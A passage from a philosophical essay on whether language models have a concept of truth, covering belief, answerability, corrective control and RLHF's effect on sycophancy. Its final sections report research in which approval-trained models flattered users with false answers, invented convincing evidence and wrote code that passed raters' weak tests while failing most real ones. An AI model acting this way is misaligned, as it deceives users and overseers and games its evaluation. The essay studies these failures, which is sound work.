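She could reasonably accept that result. A loyal party member who believes every press release is misinformed or gullible, which is a different fault from bullshitting, and clearing a chatbot of bullshitting isn't the same as recommending it. This defence works for the loyal member, but less well for a spokesman who consults the press releases because they are convenient and wouldn't mind if they were wrong. However carefully he consults them, he looks like Frankfurt's bullshitter. Yet he and the loyal member go through the same steps, so we can't tell from the steps whether someone is checking for truth or for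 agreement with the party. The same is true of a filter, so we would also have to know what the filter is for.

A check therefore does not by itself supply any of the four things that "a concept of truth" can mean. What it adds depends on the source it uses and on what happens after a bad result. Suppose the shop's filter compares answers with the current refund page, which gives 14 days, and blocks those that disagree. If the model generates "30 days", the filter blocks it and the customer gets no answer. In Nozick's terms, the deployed system passes the first condition, since it would not issue "30 days" when that is false. It fails the second, since it does not issue "14 days" when that is true. If the filter replaced the wrong figure with the one on the page, the system would pass both conditions and would track the refund period for as long as the page itself did.

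The filter's verdict would then also be a state that differs between true and false answers and affects the output. The deployed system would therefore distinguish true from false internally, although the distinction is in the filter and the model may have nothing like it. If the source is the press releases, both the distinction and the tracking disappear wherever the party is wrong. Fisher's definition doesn't require a grasp of the concept of truth, because she wrote it to apply to a machine without a mind.

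### Function by selection

Many philosophers explain what a thing is for by asking why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and pass on their hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has this function, which is why we call it defective.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how the idea extends to states that represent something. Toads have perceptual states that fire in response to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads hunt flies, and on this theory that is why they represent such objects. If one fires when nothing is there, it is wrong by the standard its own function sets. In a language model, training plays the part of natural selection, so a configuration of weights gets its function from how it helped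 lower the penalty.

Training may not be the right kind of selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how a model's internal states could refer to anything, accepts that models go through something like learning but finds it less clear that they go through the relevant sort of selection. Natural selection acts on many organisms, while a training program repeatedly adjusts a single network. This difference seems to matter less than one might think, since a typist's finger movements also have a function, and she acquired them through practice without any selection among typists.

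Selection could also distinguish the party's filter from an honest one, even if the two block the same sentences on most days. A filter that engineers revise whenever it lets a falsehood through has the function of catching falsehoods, while one they revise whenever headquarters complains has the function of protecting the party line.

### States that are supposed to be true

Hofweber and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the model itself. They want to know whether norms of rationality apply to language models, for instance the norm against believing both a statement and its negation. That depends on whether models have beliefs, and their argument about this has six steps:

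1. A state is a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness, so that a false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. A state's standard of correctness depends on its function, that is, on what it is supposed to do and not on what it happens to do.
3. Pre-training, the next-token training that produces a base model, gives internal states only the function of helping to predict the training text.
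4. A base model's states are therefore not beliefs, even if they represent the world and mostly represent it correctly.
5. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers and so select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness.
6. A properly fine-tuned model can therefore have beliefs.

On this argument, a model could also acquire a concern for truth without fine-tuning. A camera could make the model's states responsive to what is in front of the camera, or developers could train a model from the start on text selected for being true. Text that was true only by luck would not be enough, because luck does not give anything a function.

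*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes a similar division in asking whether a model's words are about the world at all. It says that a function involving the world is arguably difficult to identify in pre-training, and reports the suggestion that later training could provide one by asking models to align their output with how things are.

Hofweber and colleagues assume that states inside a model can represent the world. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, denies something close to this, attributing hallucinations to the lack of any internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false. If that is right, fine-tuning has nothing in the model to select in the way step 5 requires. This would not undermine Fisher's argument, because she takes the proposition from the ordinary meaning of the sentence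 on the screen and can leave the assessment to an outside check.

### What the standard changes

Contradictory answers show a practical difference between a model with beliefs and one without. People contradict one another all the time in the text that models learn from, so a base model that gives contradictory answers may be working as it should. The same answers are a fault in a model that aims at truth.

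To make this measurable, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a statement p, meaning how strongly it believes p. The question is "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities the model gives to all replies that amount to yes, which they write as(p), and to all that amount to no, written ds(p). The credence is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

which leaves out evasive replies. If the shop's chatbot gives 60% to yes and 20% to no when asked whether customers have 14 days, its credence is 0.75. Suppose it also has a credence of 0.5 that they do not have 14 days. The two add up to 1.25, when they should add up to 1.

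A system that aims at truth has a reason to avoid credences that break the rules of probability. One measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). The chatbot's credences score about 0.31 if the period is 14 days and 0.81 if it isn't. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375 would score 0.28 and 0.78, which is more accurate in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are more accurate in this sense, whatever the facts are. This result doesn't give a base model a reason to avoid such credences, because accuracy about the world isn't the purpose of its states.

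But the measure cannot show which kind of model one has. It relies on the model's replies, so if training has taught a chatbot to agree with its users, the measure will attribute to it a high credence in whatever they want to hear. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the measure fails for a model that can lie. They also point out that contradictory answers are ambiguous evidence, since a fine-tuned model may contradict itself because it falls short of the norm or because it learned its contradictory training text well. To separate these explanations, they propose training new models from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control.

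### Does belief require a standard of truth?

Some researchers use a less demanding idea of belief than the one in step 1. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, follow Dennett, who was willing to say that even a thermostat has beliefs. On this view, the signs of belief come in degrees and include sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency. Hase and colleagues tested models of about 100 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, which gave consistent answers to reworded questions less than 70% of the time. They concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

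In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. They report that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's output better as its capability rises. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for finding beliefs inside a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

If one of these accounts is right, a model can have beliefs without any training for truthfulness, and Hofweber and colleagues require too much for belief. But liars and flatterers also have beliefs in this thin sense, so showing that a system has them does not answer the charge that it is indifferent to whether its answers are true. Step 1 connects belief with a concern for truth, so anyone who uses the argument against Hicks and colleagues has to defend that step.

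### Does pre-training leave truth out?

Step 3 is open to a different objection. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) argues that in many contexts we should expect a system to track the truth as a means to something else. A model that must predict what follows "1241 × 123 =" in a reliable textbook will do best if it can get the product right. Hofweber and colleagues agree that truthful states will often help with prediction, but insist that the standard of correctness is still prediction. But one could also say that natural selection favoured toads' internal states because they helped toads eat, and that detecting flies was only a means to that. If a means can never become a standard of correctness, the toad's states cannot misrepresent anything, and perhaps ours cannot either.

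Hofweber and colleagues can respond by pointing to cases where the best prediction is false. A toad that fails to detect a fly misses a meal, but next-token training rewards a model for copying an error whenever the writers of the text share it. By the standard of prediction, a state that produces the "seven years of bad luck" answer from TruthfulQA is working properly. Step 3 is therefore plausible for popular misconceptions, but too sweeping for arithmetic and other subjects where writers are mostly right.

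### What fine-tuning selects for

Step 5 is only the claim that fine-tuning *can* select for truthfulness. In their conclusion, Hofweber and colleagues count models fine-tuned on human ratings among those fine-tuned for truthfulness. This assumes that raters in fact reward truthfulness, and there is evidence against that. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) warned that such training may favour answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the association between the facts a model had seen and the claims it made, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training of this kind. *The Polite Liar* (2025) infers a system's aims from its reward, much as Hofweber and colleagues do, but concludes that a system rewarded without regard to truth is already bullshitting.

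It can be hard to say what a process has selected for. In a pond where nearly every small, dark, moving thing is a fly, a toad does equally well whether it detects flies or small, dark, moving things. Similarly, as long as raters are right, training rewards answers that are true and answers that seem true to raters equally. The rewards differ only when raters are wrong or prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

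Hofweber and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that ratings may connect a model only with what the rater believes, and compare this with human perception, which may connect us only with how the world appears. If such a gap ruled out beliefs, people wouldn't have any. This reply is fair when raters make scattered mistakes, which don't push training in any particular direction, but it doesn't address a steady preference for agreeable answers. If training preserved a state because it made answers agreeable, the state's function is to produce agreeable answers, and its truth is at most a side effect. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each training method, and perhaps for each subject, since a company can check sums more easily than medical advice.

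Where fine-tuning does select for truth, the argument supports the third sense of "a concept of truth", an internal distinction that shapes the output. The model would contain states that survived training because they matched the facts and improved its answers. The model need not be right often, since a state can perform its function badly, as the diseased heart does. It also need not track the truth. If scrupulous raters had fine-tuned the shop's chatbot under the old policy, it could genuinely believe that customers get 30 days, which would now be false.

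These systems are further from grasping the concept of truth, because Davidson requires a creature that can discover it was wrong. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the models of 2024 could revise a belief in response to evidence. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, but Hofweber and colleagues regard that as a change made from outside, without any reasoning by the model. With retrieval, a chatbot that generates "30 days", receives the new refund page and then generates "14 days" has at least responded to something that looks like evidence. But its weights haven't changed, and if the next conversation starts without the page, it will probably answer "30 days" again.

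## The argument that truth-tracking comes in degrees and belongs to the whole system

If a chatbot needs to be given the refund page in every conversation, the system around it could always supply the page, or it could write each policy change into the model's weights. Shanahan considers a system of this kind, which regularly consults Wikipedia or some other trustworthy site and uses model editing to keep the model accurate. Model editing alters selected weights so that the model produces a new fact, without a full round of training. He asks whether such a system would meet his requirement that beliefs respond to evidence.

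He cautiously answers that talk of belief becomes more compelling for the whole system, but he compares the system with Alice, a person who looks up Rwanda's southern neighbour in Wikipedia. More changes in her than a record of which words tend to follow which. She shares a world with other speakers, and our expectations of someone who believes something come from that shared life.

Researchers have since tried something close to Shanahan's case. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) took changes made to Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned them into more than 500,000 questions with answers. They then updated five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one batch at a time. Methods that edit selected weights, including some by the research group Shanahan had cited, broke down within the first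 few hundred updates.

Retrieval did far better. The system stored the questions and answers and fetched the two closest matches to each new question. It was almost always right when a question used the stored wording, 79% of the time when the question was rephrased, and 66% when it was written in the style of a character such as a pirate. It barely helped with questions that combine two updates. For example, a question might ask who makes the thing the podcast is named after, which requires knowing that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The system fetched both facts in only 10% of these cases, and even then the models struggled to combine them.

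These models are small, and a current system can search, read the result and search again, so current systems probably do better. The weakness in combining facts still matters for Shanahan's question. A person who learns that the refund period is now 14 days also concludes that shoes bought three weeks ago can't be returned. If a system repeats the new period but draws no such conclusions, it is hard to say that it has updated a belief rather than just an answer.

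### Shanahan's ladder

Some readers, Grzankowski and colleagues among them, took Shanahan's original paper to mean that a chatbot is nothing more than a next-token predictor. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects that view and regrets the sentences that suggested it. He says his subject is how we use words. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the appropriate word for what a model outputs, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. How appropriate it is depends on the system, and he arranges systems in a rising order:

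1. A base model does nothing until a larger system runs it. We can say that it encodes knowledge, but belief is bound up with behaviour, and a base model has none.
2. A simple chatbot adds two loops, one that samples tokens and one that alternates between the user and the model. It behaves, so it is natural to remark that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper. But it cannot walk over to a pot and find out whether there is water in it.
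3. Some models take images as well as text.
4. Some systems can act, for example by fetching web pages or running code.
5. An embodied system controls a robot, or a figure in a simulated world, and receives input from its camera.

For Shanahan, the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where someone goes to look at something and then adjusts what they say and do. Each step up the ladder brings a system closer to doing this, so the word needs fewer caveats.

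He had already raised doubts about the upper steps. A model that labels a photograph "a dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture rather than to the dog. In SayCan, an early robot system, the language model proposed actions such as finding a sponge, and a separate perception module estimated which of them the robot could carry out. The language model had learned from text alone.

The ladder ranks systems by how much they resemble people, which is a poor guide to whether a given answer depends on a given fact. A robot that can look into the pot may have no information about the shop's refund period, while a chatbot without a body can state it correctly every time if it is connected to the shop's database. To explain that difference, we need an account that considers each kind of fact separately.

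### Answerability, inherited and live

Brett Reynolds offers such an account in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a preprint from August 2026. He assesses an "arrangement", his term for a language model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and reviewers at work on a particular task. An arrangement is roughly the deployed system, except that its parts can change from one question to the next.

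Reynolds calls an output answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts, corrects or withdraws. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a calibrated laboratory test, in which case standard samples, logs and later uses of the result can all expose an error. A text-only system might produce the same sentence because numbers like that are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and may be true in both, but if it were false, little in the text-only system would change it.

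Answerability can be derivative or live. It is derivative when the model inherits the effects of corrections that people made before its training. For example, a model trained on textbooks and newspapers benefits from their writers and editors having removed many errors. The corrections must have been aimed at the facts, though. Propagandists correct one another towards the party line, and a model trained on their work inherits those corrections instead. Answerability is live when a new mismatch between the answer and the facts can still change the answer. The shop chatbot's "30 days" was derivatively answerable to last year's policy, but it had no live answerability to this week's.

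Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean whatever makes a system's successes likely to continue in new conditions. Reynolds's "answerability" is closer to Nozick's conditions, since it concerns what would happen to an answer that didn't match the facts. But it allows for slow and partial effects, such as a company withdrawing an answer weeks later.

His diagnosis also differs from that of Hicks and colleagues, who find indifference. He finds that the relevant facts have no route into the answer, and writes that his account "asks for a route, not a better attitude". Engineers can inspect a route and remove it to see what changes, so part of the dispute can be settled without first deciding whether a machine can have attitudes.

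### Five features of corrective control

A system can be answerable to a fact without being able to put itself right. Reynolds reserves the term corrective control for systems with a live route that lets them detect and repair a fresh error. It requires five features:

- Target access: changes in the relevant fact reach the system.
- Detectability: the system can register a mismatch by comparing its output with some standard.
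- Independence of the check: the check does not simply repeat the error of whatever produced the answer.
- Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- Effective uptake: the system can respond in time, with a change that brings the answer closer to the fact.

Each of the five features must be present to at least a small degree, and all five must lie on one connected path. Reynolds illustrates this with a thermometer connected to a monitor that checks it against a separate standard. The thermometer drifts and the monitor correctly raises alerts, but everyone ignores them. The first four features are present but the fifth is missing, so the arrangement cannot correct itself. A filter that only logs mismatches has the same defect.

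Corrective control comes in degrees, but Reynolds doesn't measure it on a single scale. One system ranks above another if it is at least as strong on every feature and stronger on at least one. If one has a more independent check and the other identifies errors more precisely, there may be no way to rank them. He also distinguishes a system's capacity to correct errors from the number of corrections it makes, since a nearly flawless system may need few corrections and a mediocre checker may make many if the model it checks is poor.

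The following table applies the five features to the refund example. This application is the reference's, not Reynolds's. The fact in question is the current refund period, which the shop changed after the model's training ended.

| Add-on | Target access | Detectability | Independence of the check | Attribution | Effective uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | None after training ends | None | No check | None | None until someone retrains the model |
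| Output filter that blocks answers contradicting the current refund page | Yes, through the page | Yes | High if a script compares the numbers, perhaps lower if a similar model does | Good, since it identifies the wrong figure | Partial, since it stops the false answer but supplies no true one |
| Retrieval of the current refund page before the model answers | Yes, through the page | Weak, since no separate step compares the answer with the page | No separate check | Weak | Weak, since the page shapes the answer but nothing repairs a misreading |

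The filter ranks above retrieval on these features, but retrieval would serve the customer better, because a model that follows the page gives her "14 days" and the filter gives her no answer. So a system can track a fact without being able to correct itself. Corrective control matters when something goes wrong between retrieving the page and answering, for instance when the model uses the wrong paragraph, such as the one on faulty goods. A system that retrieves the page, checks the model's draft against it and sends a wrong draft back for rewriting could have all five features, as long as the shop keeps the page up to date.

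### Reference does not settle which errors a system can catch

Much of the philosophical debate about language models concerns whether their words refer to anything. In 2020 Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people, learns to predict their messages and tries to impersonate one of them. They argued that the octopus's replies have no connection with what the people are talking about. In 2024 Mandelkern and Linzen imagined Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text. They argued that his words do refer to things outside the chamber.

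Reynolds doesn't take sides, because the octopus and Izzy share a limitation whichever side is right. They learn about the world mainly through text, so an error that nobody mentions in the text cannot change what they produce. If a storm destroyed one of the islands' huts overnight and nobody wrote about it, both would go on describing the hut as it was.

The same holds for the shop. Suppose the chatbot's words "your refund period" refer to this shop's refund period, perhaps because the customer used them that way and the chatbot picked them up from her. The answer "30 days" is then a false claim about the right subject, but the chatbot is no better able to discover the mistake, because that depends on the system's connections to the fact.

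This is a good reason not to infer too much from successful arguments about meaning. Those arguments still matter, because we cannot say which facts a system should be judged against until we know what its sentences are about.

### Predictions for different systems

If Reynolds is right, an addition to a model should help mainly with the tasks that need the route it supplies. He makes a prediction for each kind of system:

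- A text-only system should do well where a large body of stable text covers the subject, and badly on facts that are recent, obscure or known only by perception or measurement.
- A model fine-tuned on instructions or human ratings should converse better. Its answers should become more accurate mainly where the raters had evidence about the facts.
- A system with retrieval should improve on recently changed facts and those with a written source, but remain weak where the task needs observation or experiment.
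- A system that uses tools or runs code should improve where it calls the right tool and interprets the result correctly, and most of all where test results guide a revision. It should also make new errors, for instance by relying on stale data.
- A system that takes images or sound should improve on tasks that depend on perception, with no general gain in calibrated measurement.
- A system that acts in the world, or that experts review, should correct itself best where the feedback is quick and competent.

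He also predicts that text-only systems will preserve general patterns better than exact details. Such a system may write fluently about a field of research but invent quotations, reference numbers and author lists. The fabricated court cases and biology papers of 2023 fit this prediction. Retrieval should be especially helpful with these details, because it supplies individual records that training on text does not reliably preserve.

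A small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed. This result might seem to count against the first prediction. Reynolds replies that a full list of moves determines the position, whereas this week's refund policy can't be worked out from last year's text. He expects inherited structure to be strong only where the training sequences contain the relevant information.

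Most of these predictions are unsurprising, and an engineer who had never heard of corrective control would make several of them. They also concern only the direction of an effect, since Reynolds says his account does not determine its size. They are a serious test only when someone varies the routes and the tasks together.

He proposes to do this in medicine. Researchers would prepare two sets of questions, one that a system can answer from guidelines or institutional records and one that requires a current observation, measurement or calculation for a particular patient, or a judgement about what a treatment would cause. They would then test systems with retrieval and with a measurement tool on both sets. In an invented example, a model on its own might get 50% on each set, and retrieval might raise this to 80% for the record-dependent questions and 55% for the patient-specific ones. The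 gains of 30 and 5 points differ by 25 points, which is the kind of interaction he expects. The measurement tool should help more with the patient-specific questions. If retrieval alone helped equally with both sets, that would count against his distinction.

Nobody has reported the results of this experiment, but there is evidence about parts of it. According to *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, Goodell and colleagues tested systems on clinical calculations. Task-specific calculator tools reduced the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based systems and from 88% to 16% for systems based on LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. The tools did better than approaches based on retrieval or running code alone. These results fit Reynolds's prediction about calculation, but Goodell and colleagues had no matching set of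 questions that depend on records, so they tested only half of the pattern.

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* reports that a system for cancer care produced 87.2% of 109 expected statements about 20 patient cases, while GPT-4 alone produced 30.3%. The system had both tools and retrieval, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

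### A rival explanation in terms of information

Perhaps the crossing pattern depends only on the information each source supplies. Retrieval supplies guidelines and a blood-pressure monitor supplies a reading, and the pattern would be expected simply because different questions need different information. Reynolds concedes that the clinical experiment could not distinguish this explanation from his own.

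Much depends on what counts as available information. The simplest version counts only the relevant material within the system's reach before it answers, and this version is a real competitor. The broadest version counts everything the system can use to produce its final answer, including its checks and its responses to them. It can fit any result after the fact, because a researcher can describe whatever helped as an increase in information. It then summarises the system's performance without showing how to improve it.

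To distinguish the two accounts, Reynolds proposes comparing two checkers with the same information and accuracy, one from the same family as the model being checked and one trained separately. He predicts that the checker whose errors overlap less with the model's will be more useful. On the simple information account, the two checkers would be equally useful. A third account, which counts what each source adds to the others, could also predict the difference, but only by treating independence as part of what a source adds.

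An invented example shows why overlap could matter and why it isn't enough. A model and two checkers each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. Checker A repeats 80 of the model's errors, so it disagrees with the other 20. Checker B repeats only 20 and disagrees with 80, four times as many. But B also makes 80 errors of its own, on questions the model got right, where A makes only 20. If the system simply replaces the model's answer with the checker's, it will get 900 right with either one, exactly as before. B becomes more useful when a disagreement sends the system to some further source that can settle it. Reynolds allows for this by counting harmful interventions along with repairs, and by requiring both checkers to operate under the same revision policy. The choice of policy could decide the result. (The overlap between real models and their checkers is an empirical matter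 for the discussion of output filters.)

Reynolds says his account would lose its claim to be useful if a simpler information account, fixed in advance, predicted new combinations of systems and tasks equally well. He has tried the planned analysis on simulated data, but agrees that this cannot support the claim because he chose how to generate the data. The deployed checker he discusses is a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent. It illustrates detection and uptake, but it checks whether actions are safe rather than whether statements are true, and nobody has measured how far its errors overlap with the agent's. For now, his account is better supported as a way to design experiments than as a tested theory.

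### Does the property belong to the model or the system?

To someone asking whether a language model has any concept of truth, an answer about databases and reviewers may seem to change the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts how philosophers have argued over a similar move since 1980. John Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside receive fluent replies in Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word. Defenders of machine understanding answered that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that he could memorise the instructions and the database, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

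Some critics deny that memorising the rules would make Searle identical to the system. Whoever is right about understanding, his reply does not carry over to truth-tracking. Suppose he memorised the shop's refund page and went outside. When the policy next changed, his answers would no longer match it, because he would remember the old text but have no connection to the page. The same is true of a model fine-tuned on the page. The tracking belonged to the larger system, and someone can remove it without changing the model.

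For a customer who wants to know whether she can rely on an answer, the whole system is therefore the right thing to assess. Its reliability doesn't show whether the model itself tracks truth, just as a clerk's correct sums don't show whether he knows arithmetic if he used a calculator. Hicks and colleagues make their claim about ChatGPT, which is a product, but defend it with an argument about the language model inside. If they restricted the claim to the model, it might still hold even if retrieval and filters make the product's answers follow the facts, but it would be less relevant to what customers receive.

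Beliefs may belong to something other than the whole deployed system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are systems built around a model, can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. On Jerry Fodor's theory, for instance, thinking requires an inner language, and English fills that role for these agents. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that we talk to a virtual entity that has "quasi-beliefs" and is tied to the memory of one conversation. A filter outside that conversation is presumably not part of the entity. If the chatbot drafts "30 days" and the filter blocks it, the entity has a false quasi-belief, but the deployed system avoids the false statement.

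Reynolds avoids this problem because, in his account, an arrangement need not have a mind. For the same reason, corrective control cannot amount to a grasp of truth. Like Davidson's surprise, it involves discovering an error. But a thermometer whose monitor reset it automatically could have all five features, and nobody would say it had the idea that its earlier reading was false.

### When a person does the checking

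If truth-tracking belongs to the whole system, we have to know where the system ends. Reynolds counts human reviewers as part of it if they receive the output, have relevant evidence and can block or revise it. Users who check a claim add to the system's ability to correct errors, but only for that claim. Later readers count if their check can still affect what happens to the answer within a period chosen in advance. Without such a limit, he points out, every deployment would get credit for all of human science.

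Oddly, this means that two customers can get the same answer from the same chatbot, yet only one of them belongs to a system with corrective control over the refund period. One reads "30 days", checks the shop's website and corrects the figure, while the other believes what she reads. A shop could even do better on this measure by running a chatbot so unreliable that everyone learned to check it. Reynolds can accept this, because his verdicts always concern a particular arrangement, but it means that a claim about "the system" has no clear meaning until one says who is in it.

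His distinction between a capacity and its use is also harder to apply when the system includes people. When people ignore the thermometer's alerts, he says the system lacks a capacity, because those people are part of it. Yet the lawyer who filed invented cases in 2023 could have looked up each one. It is hard to say whether the lawyer and ChatGPT together lacked corrective control or had it and failed to use it. Engineers can inspect a machine's connections, but often the only evidence of how people will respond to an alert is how they have responded before.

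When judging a product, it seems best to define the system as what the company supplies, including any reviewers it employs, and to measure separately how often users check the answers. By that standard, the shop's chatbot without add-ons has no corrective control over what it says about the refund period, however many customers check the website.

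## Does training on human approval aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can give states inside a model the function of being true, provided it rewards truthful answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, rewards answers that people prefer. Whether it selects for truth depends on what the raters prefer and how strongly the training pushes the model towards those preferences.

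### From comparisons to a new model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI produced a starting model by training GPT-3 to predict these answers. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt.

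OpenAI then fitted a second network, the reward model, to these rankings. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). For each pair in which a rater preferred answer A to answer B, the penalty is −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Lowering this penalty fits the gap between two rewards to how often raters prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the answer with the higher reward, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The formula has no term for truth, so the reward model favours true answers only as far as the raters did.

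Finally, the training program adjusts the starting model, π₀, to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it began. The new model, π, should maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

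If nothing limits the choice of probabilities, the problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study what the method does. With β as above (they use the letter for its inverse), it is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution π* and rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it costs nothing when π equals π*.

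Suppose a customer writes to a shop's chatbot, "I have 30 days to return these, don't I?" The starting model gives a probability of 0.5 to a true answer, "No, 14", and 0.5 to a flattering false one, "Yes, you're quite right". The rewards are 1 for the true answer and 2 for the false one, and β is 1. Multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward) gives 1.36 and 3.69, so the false answer's probability rises to 3.69/5.05, or about 0.73. The objective rises from 1.5 to 1.62. If the model always gave the false answer, the objective would be only 1.31, because the penalty for diverging from the starting model would increase by more than the expected reward.

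A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of raters preferred the false but flattering answer, so in this example the model reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.5 it would give the false answer 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead the model to give the false answer almost every time. The result also depends on how likely the false answer was before training. If its probability began at 1%, training with β at 1 would raise it only to 2.7%, though training with β at 0.1 would still raise it above 99%.

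Real training only approximates this solution, and OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary next-token training to preserve performance on other tasks. But the formula shows that any concern for truth must come from the starting model's probabilities or from what the raters put into the rewards.

### What the raters knew

OpenAI asked its raters to consider truth. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues reproduce describe a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and raters should not accept "It's not totally clear", because a good answer would reject the premise. For most tasks, these instructions rank truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. However, they were written for the final evaluation. While the training data was being produced, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, above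 truthfulness. OpenAI explained that any other order would require difficult design decisions, which it left to future work.

The raters also had limited means of checking answers. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, note that they were not experts on every subject. A rater who knows little about antelopes still knows that they are animals that eat and breathe, and can reject an answer that conflicts with this. That tests whether the answer fits what she already believes. OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, which keeps out uninformed judgments but leaves the reward model with less guidance on specialist subjects. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Where it measured agreement between the training raters, they made the same choice about 73% of the time.

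Munn and colleagues conclude that rating mixes several theories of truth, including correspondence with reality, coherence with other beliefs, and usefulness. But raters who compare an answer with the world, or with what they already know, are trying to find out whether it is true, while raters who judge its usefulness may not be. OpenAI had told its raters to put usefulness to the user first.

Raters can also reward the appearance of a good quality. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to favour humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that this could not be predicted accurately, followed by a list of outcomes from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher, and in this case the hedging had little to do with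 how uncertain the outcome was.

### Convincing raters of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes models more accurate or only more convincing. One model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another model of the same size wrote programs to solve set problems.

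For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the raters, who mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

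Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten minutes for each program, were paid more for correct judgments, and did not know which model had produced each one. Their approval rose in all three set-ups, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
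|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The raters used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's, so less effort does not explain the result. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's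 program.

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than tossing a coin. But the raters were wrong 42.9% of the time even before the training, which suggests that three minutes was hardly enough to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters can barely check. The models were also small for such hard tasks. If a model cannot easily become more accurate, the easiest way to earn more reward is to become more convincing. A stronger model might become both.

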